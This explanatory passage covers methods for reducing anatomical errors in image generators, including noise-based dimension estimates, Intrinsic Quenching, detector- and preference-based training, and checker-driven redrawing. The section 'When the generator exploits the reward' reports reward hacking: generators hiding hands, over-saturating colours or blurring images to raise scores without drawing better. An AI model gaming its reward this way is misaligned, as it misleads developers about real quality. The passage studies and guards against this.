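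A generator may allow more directions than real photographs do. If it treats the number of fingers as something that can vary, like skin colour, its images of hands gain extra directions. The researchers estimate the number of directions around a generated image as follows:

1. The program adds weak noise ε to the image.
2. The generator's own network estimates this noise as ε̂.
3. The program adds up the squared differences between ε and ε̂ over all the values in the image.
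4. It repeats this with other samples of noise, 32 in all, and averages the totals.

The result is

local intrinsic dimension ≈ average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²

This works because a network can detect noise only if the noise makes the image less plausible. Suppose a wire runs from left to right, and noise moves a bead on it 0.8 to the right, 0.3 down and 1.1 towards the viewer. The bead's position relative to the wire reveals the last two movements, so the network estimates them correctly. But the bead could have started anywhere along the wire, so the network's best estimate of the first movement is 0. The squared error is 0.8² = 0.64. Over many samples it averages 1, because the noise has a variance of 1 in each direction. This average equals the number of dimensions in which the bead can move without leaving the wire.

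Faulty hands had clearly higher values than correct ones. The difference was much less clear for faces, animals, digits and simple shapes, where the AUC was between 0.57 and 0.66 (guessing gives 0.5).

A high value may also occur because a network trained only on normal hands is bad at removing noise from a six-fingered one, which would raise the squared error without any extra direction. The estimate would then measure how unfamiliar the image is to the network, though it could still help to correct the hand.

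### Steering samples towards fewer directions

Intrinsic Quenching uses the estimate while the image is still forming. At a few steps, the program predicts the finished image x̂₀, estimates its local intrinsic dimension (LID), and calculates which change to the noisy image would lower it. It then replaces the score s with

s̃(x) = s(x) − λ · ∇LID(x̂₀)

For hands, the researchers applied this correction only while the noise was between about 6 and 2.5 per cent of its maximum strength. They set λ so that the correction was always 8 per cent as large as the ordinary change, and did not correct the 40 per cent of images with the lowest values. In a test with points from 25 peaks, correcting every sample moved the points to the centres of the peaks and removed nearly all their natural variation.

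The table shows the percentage of images with structural errors. The RODS column gives the better of its two versions in each row.

| Images | Ordinary sampling | RODS | Intrinsic Quenching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 29.3 | 25.8 | 9.0 |
| Hands, flow-matching generator | 43.8 | 41.4 | 7.8 |
| Human faces | 8.2 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| Animal faces | 6.9 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 37.3 | 41.8 | 10.2 |
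| Simple shapes | 25.8 | 28.9 | 9.4 |
| Hands from SDXL | 77.1 | 67.5 | 53.1 |

The improvement on hands is far too large to be due to chance, but the improvement on animal faces could be. Two machine-learning researchers labelled most of the images without being told which method had produced each one. However, each method's image always appeared in the same position on the screen, so the annotators could have learned to recognise the best method. They selected the corrected hands as among the best looking 68 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for ordinary sampling. FID was slightly worse.

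The SDXL result comes from 64 images generated from a single prompt, which asked for an open left hand and named all five fingers. More than half of the hands were still faulty. The researchers could tune the method to individual pictures, but they found no setting that worked for every kind of SDXL image. They suggest that because SDXL produces such varied images, a high value may reflect a legitimately complicated background rather than an extra finger.

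Most of the computing cost comes from the repeated noise samples, and fewer samples worked nearly as well on hands.

| Noise samples | Time compared with ordinary sampling | Faulty hands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 29.3% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 13.5% |
| 8 | 2.4 | 9.8% |
| 32 | 6.7 | 9.0% |

On SDXL, generation took 1.5 times as long with 2 samples and 6.7 times as long with 32. The researchers reduced faulty SDXL hands using 16 samples, but they have not shown that 2 would achieve the same reduction.

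Intrinsic Quenching can also help where nobody has a template for the correct structure. The researchers reconstructed brain scans from incomplete X-ray data, then used a network to detect five types of bleeding. The network's average precision, which is 1 for perfect detection, was 0.27 on ordinary reconstructions, 0.31 on those made with Intrinsic Quenching and 0.38 on the original scans.

### Turning judgements into training

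Sampling corrections add to the cost of every image. Further training costs more at first but leaves the speed of the generator unchanged. It often uses a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgements. If people have chosen between pairs of images, the network learns a score r for each image such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the model gives image A a score of 2 and image B a score of 0, it predicts that people will prefer A 88 per cent of the time. If people have marked defects in images instead of comparing them, the network can learn to predict the probability that each pixel is part of a defect.

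Developers can use these scores for reinforcement learning, as in Flow-GRPO. When the reward model is a neural network, they can also calculate how each weight in the generator affects the score and adjust the weights directly.

*DiffDoctor* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) corrects errors using a detector trained on images with marked defects. Detectors trained on earlier datasets flagged nearly every hand and face. Hand errors are the most common label in all five of the datasets that Burgess and colleagues compared, so a detector can learn to associate hands themselves with defects. To address this, Wang and colleagues added real photographs, which have no generation errors, and manually marked defects in 2,000 difficult generated images. They also used the detector to label more images automatically, bringing the total to more than a million.

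They then had the generator draw pictures from 3,000 prompts and adjusted it to reduce

L = average of C over all pixels with C > 0.1

where C is the detector's estimate that a pixel is part of a defect. Only the last quarter of the sampling steps contributed to the adjustment, which saved memory.

The next table shows how often the detector flagged an image before and after this training. In a separate test, 24 people compared pictures from the two versions of each generator and chose the one with fewer artefacts. The fourth column gives the result to expect if the detector's rates were right, people always chose the clean image when only one was clean, and they guessed otherwise:

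expected share = 0.5 + (rate before − rate after) / 2

| Generator | Flagged before | Flagged after | Expected to prefer the trained version | Preferred the trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 82.7% | 22.0% | 80% | 64% |
| SDXL | 55.3% | 27.5% | 64% | 68% |
| Kolors | 65.3% | 29.3% | 68% | 61% |

People's choices confirm that the training helped all three generators, but for FLUX.1 they suggest a much smaller improvement than the detector's measurements do. The researchers used the same detector for training and for measuring defects, so part of the apparent gain may come from the detector's errors.

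Training on a general score for human preference left the share of flagged FLUX.1 images at 81 per cent and raised the share for SDXL from 55 to 81 per cent. The artefact detector does not cover errors that require reasoning to recognise, such as objects floating without support.

### Training on damaged copies

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generator on pairs of images without a separate reward model. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* applied a version called ASAP to anatomy. To make each pair, the researchers took a generated picture that annotators had checked and damaged one part of it. An editing model redrew a hand or face with a deliberate error, or a program altered the skeleton and generated the picture again. Eleven annotators examined about 25,000 pairs and kept 10,652.

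For each pair, training calculates the gap

δ = [E₀(good) − E(good)] − [E₀(bad) − E(bad)]

where E₀ is the original generator's error in estimating noise and E is the error of the generator in training. A positive gap means that the generator has improved more on the good image than on the damaged one.

Ordinary DPO keeps rewarding a larger gap, which the generator can produce by getting worse at the damaged image. Since the two images are nearly identical outside the damaged part, this could also harm correct content. ASAP instead sets a small, fixed target gap of 0.01 and gives errors in the damaged region 11 times the normal weight.

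The table compares several ways of training FLUX.1-dev. Gemini 3 Pro judged the anatomy, and HPSv3, a reward model, predicted how much people would like the images.

| Training | Images with anatomical errors | HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 10.31 |
| Good images only | 39.1% | 10.32 |
| Good and damaged images, ordinary DPO | 29.3% | 9.68 |
| Good and damaged images, ASAP | 28.9% | 10.36 |

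In another comparison, the researchers ran ordinary DPO on pairs of separately generated images, ranked by a reward model. The error rate stayed at 41.5 per cent. Two separate images differ in lighting, pose and background as well as anatomy, so a preference between them gives little information about the fingers. Pairing an image with a damaged copy of itself removes most of these other differences.

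Human raters confirmed the improvement on FLUX.1-dev, but they still found anatomical errors in 85.7 per cent of SDXL images after training, down from 97.5 per cent. The prompts were deliberately hard, with many gestures and held objects. The method only partly corrects severe distortions, so it works best on a generator that already produces mostly plausible bodies.

### When the generator exploits the reward

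A generator can raise its reward without drawing better, a problem known as over-optimisation or reward hacking. Suppose a reward model deducts a point for every malformed hand, and 30 per cent of a generator's portraits contain one. Learning to draw hands correctly would raise the average score by 0.3 points per portrait, but so would showing everyone with their hands in their pockets. If the reward model also learned from ratings that favoured retouched portraits, glossy skin could raise the score more than a correct hand. The score could therefore rise even if the generator had learned nothing about anatomy.

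A generator could exploit even a sensible rule. Gemini's instructions in the ASAP tests were not to flag fingers hidden by a fist or an object, because a hidden finger is not an error. ASAP did not train on Gemini's verdicts, but a generator trained on them could lower its error rate by drawing more fists.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the open generator Janus-Pro with different rewards. A reward for predicted human preference led to vivid, over-saturated colours, while a reward from an object detector led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. All the rewards they tried also led to structural errors, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

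After the larger version of Janus-Pro was trained with the preference reward, GPT-4o rated its images as more beautiful (0.65, up from 0.55) but less realistic (0.47, down from 0.55).

To find out why, Hong and colleagues tested the reward models on 202 pairs of images from the same prompts, with an artefact in only one image of each pair. The predicted-preference model scored the clean image higher 53 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. The best of the eight existing models was right 68 per cent of the time. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because an object such as a chair is still recognisable with a twisted leg.

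The same weakness makes classifiers vulnerable to fooling images. Reward training resembles Nguyen and colleagues' search for such images, except that it changes the generator instead of a single image. It will tend to push the generator toward images that the reward model scores too highly, even though the developers did not intend to fool the reward model.

Training failed more drastically when Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1 with a detector that flagged almost every hand and face. The generator could not avoid the flags by drawing hands and faces correctly, and its images became a blur. Their score on ImageReward, another model of human preference, fell from 1.18 to −0.90. Even with the better detector, the images became unnaturally smooth after ten rounds of training. Stopping after three rounds avoided this, as did mixing in ordinary training on real photographs.

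Hong and colleagues instead added a second reward, ArtifactReward. They ask a vision-language model whether a picture contains artefacts and use the probability of "no" as the score. About 200 labelled images were enough to refine the wording of the question. This reward scored the clean image higher in 80 per cent of the pairs. Combining it with the preference reward raised the realism rating from 0.47 to 0.66 but lowered the beauty rating to 0.58.

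These ratings don't measure how often defects occur, and GPT-4o missed most bodily defects in Burgess and colleagues' test when given only a simple instruction. Some of the gain in realism may therefore come from more natural colours. ArtifactReward also still scored the faulty image higher in about a fifth of the pairs, so prolonged training could exploit its mistakes too.

A reward can also leave part of the output unchecked. *InfinityHuman* (2025) trains a video generator with a hand-specific reward model that scores one random frame per clip. This can discourage malformed hands, but a single frame cannot show whether a finger appears or disappears between frames.

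### Planning, inspecting and redrawing

An image-generation system can also check each picture before the user sees it. A language model first turns the request into a plan, such as "a woman waving with her right hand, palm forward, left hand on a bicycle". The generator draws a draft, and a vision-language model compares it with the plan and writes an instruction for correcting any faults. An editing model changes the picture, and the cycle repeats until the check finds no faults or the system reaches its computing limit.

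*Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026) describes a system that corrects images over several rounds. A verifier model scores how well each image matches the prompt. A critic model writes the next instruction and decides whether to continue with the best image so far, go back, restart or stop. The system divides a fixed number of images between parallel attempts and rounds of correction. With 12 images, for example, it could generate 12 separate pictures, or start with 3 and correct each one three times.

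Correcting a picture has the greatest advantage over generating new ones when the prompt contains many requirements. Suppose there are ten requirements and the generator meets each one 80 per cent of the time. Only 11 per cent of pictures meet all ten, so four separate attempts produce at least one fully correct picture 37 per cent of the time. If the generator instead makes one picture and then three corrections, each of which targets a single fault and works 80 per cent of the time, the final picture is fully correct about 75 per cent of the time. This assumes that the checker finds every fault and that no correction damages anything else. For a close-up of one hand that only needs the right number of fingers, a correction with the same success rate has no advantage over a new picture.

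In April 2026, OpenAI added a reasoning model to its image generation with GPT Image 2. The first of two updates that autumn offered a choice between a faster version and a slower, more detailed one. GPT Image 2 was much better at rendering text, but other parts of the generator may also have changed, so it is unclear how much the reasoning contributed. A direct test would have people count the errors in images made by the same generator with reasoning switched on and off.

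### How a weak checker limits the gain

Drawing several pictures and keeping the best is simpler than correcting them, but it depends just as much on the checker. Take the hand generator that made errors in 29.3 per cent of images. If it draws two independent hands, both are faulty 8.6 per cent of the time, so a perfect checker would reduce the error rate to that level. If the checker is right in a share a of the cases where only one hand is faulty, the error rate is

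p² + 2p(1 − p)(1 − a)

where p is the original rate. With ArtifactReward's accuracy of 80 per cent, this gives 17 per cent. With the predicted-preference model's 53 per cent, it gives 28 per cent, so the second picture is almost wasted. Intrinsic Quenching reached 9.8 per cent in 2.4 times the normal time and needs no checker. It is therefore about as good as choosing perfectly between two hands, at a slightly higher cost, at least on a generator that draws only hands.

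More attempts do not overcome a checker's blind spot. If a generator redraws each picture until the checker accepts it, the share of accepted pictures that are faulty is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where r is the share of faulty pictures that the checker rejects and f is the share of sound ones that it rejects by mistake. With the simple instruction in Burgess and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an r of about 0.44 and an f of about 0.20. If 30 per cent of the original pictures were faulty, 23 per cent of the accepted ones would be too, however many times the generator tried again. A checker that reports five fingers on every hand has an r of 0 and removes no finger errors at all.

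A vision-language model used as a checker may miss errors, because such models often report the usual number of parts even when the image shows a different number, and many also misjudge the direction of shadows. Unnecessary corrections can also do harm. If the checker rejects a correctly drawn hand, the editing model may redraw it with a fault that the checker then misses.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many pictures can also lead to over-optimisation, even though the generator does not change. A judge that overrates glossy skin has little opportunity to favour it among 2 pictures, but among 100 some will be unusually glossy, and one of those is likely to score highest whether or not its hands are correct.

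A specialised checker could do much better on some structures. Fu and colleagues' fingertip counter was over 99 per cent accurate on clear hands. If it rejected 99 per cent of faulty hands and 1 per cent of sound ones, redrawing the rejected images would reduce the share of faulty hands from 30 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. But its training images showed open hands, so it would probably be much less reliable when an object hides some fingers.
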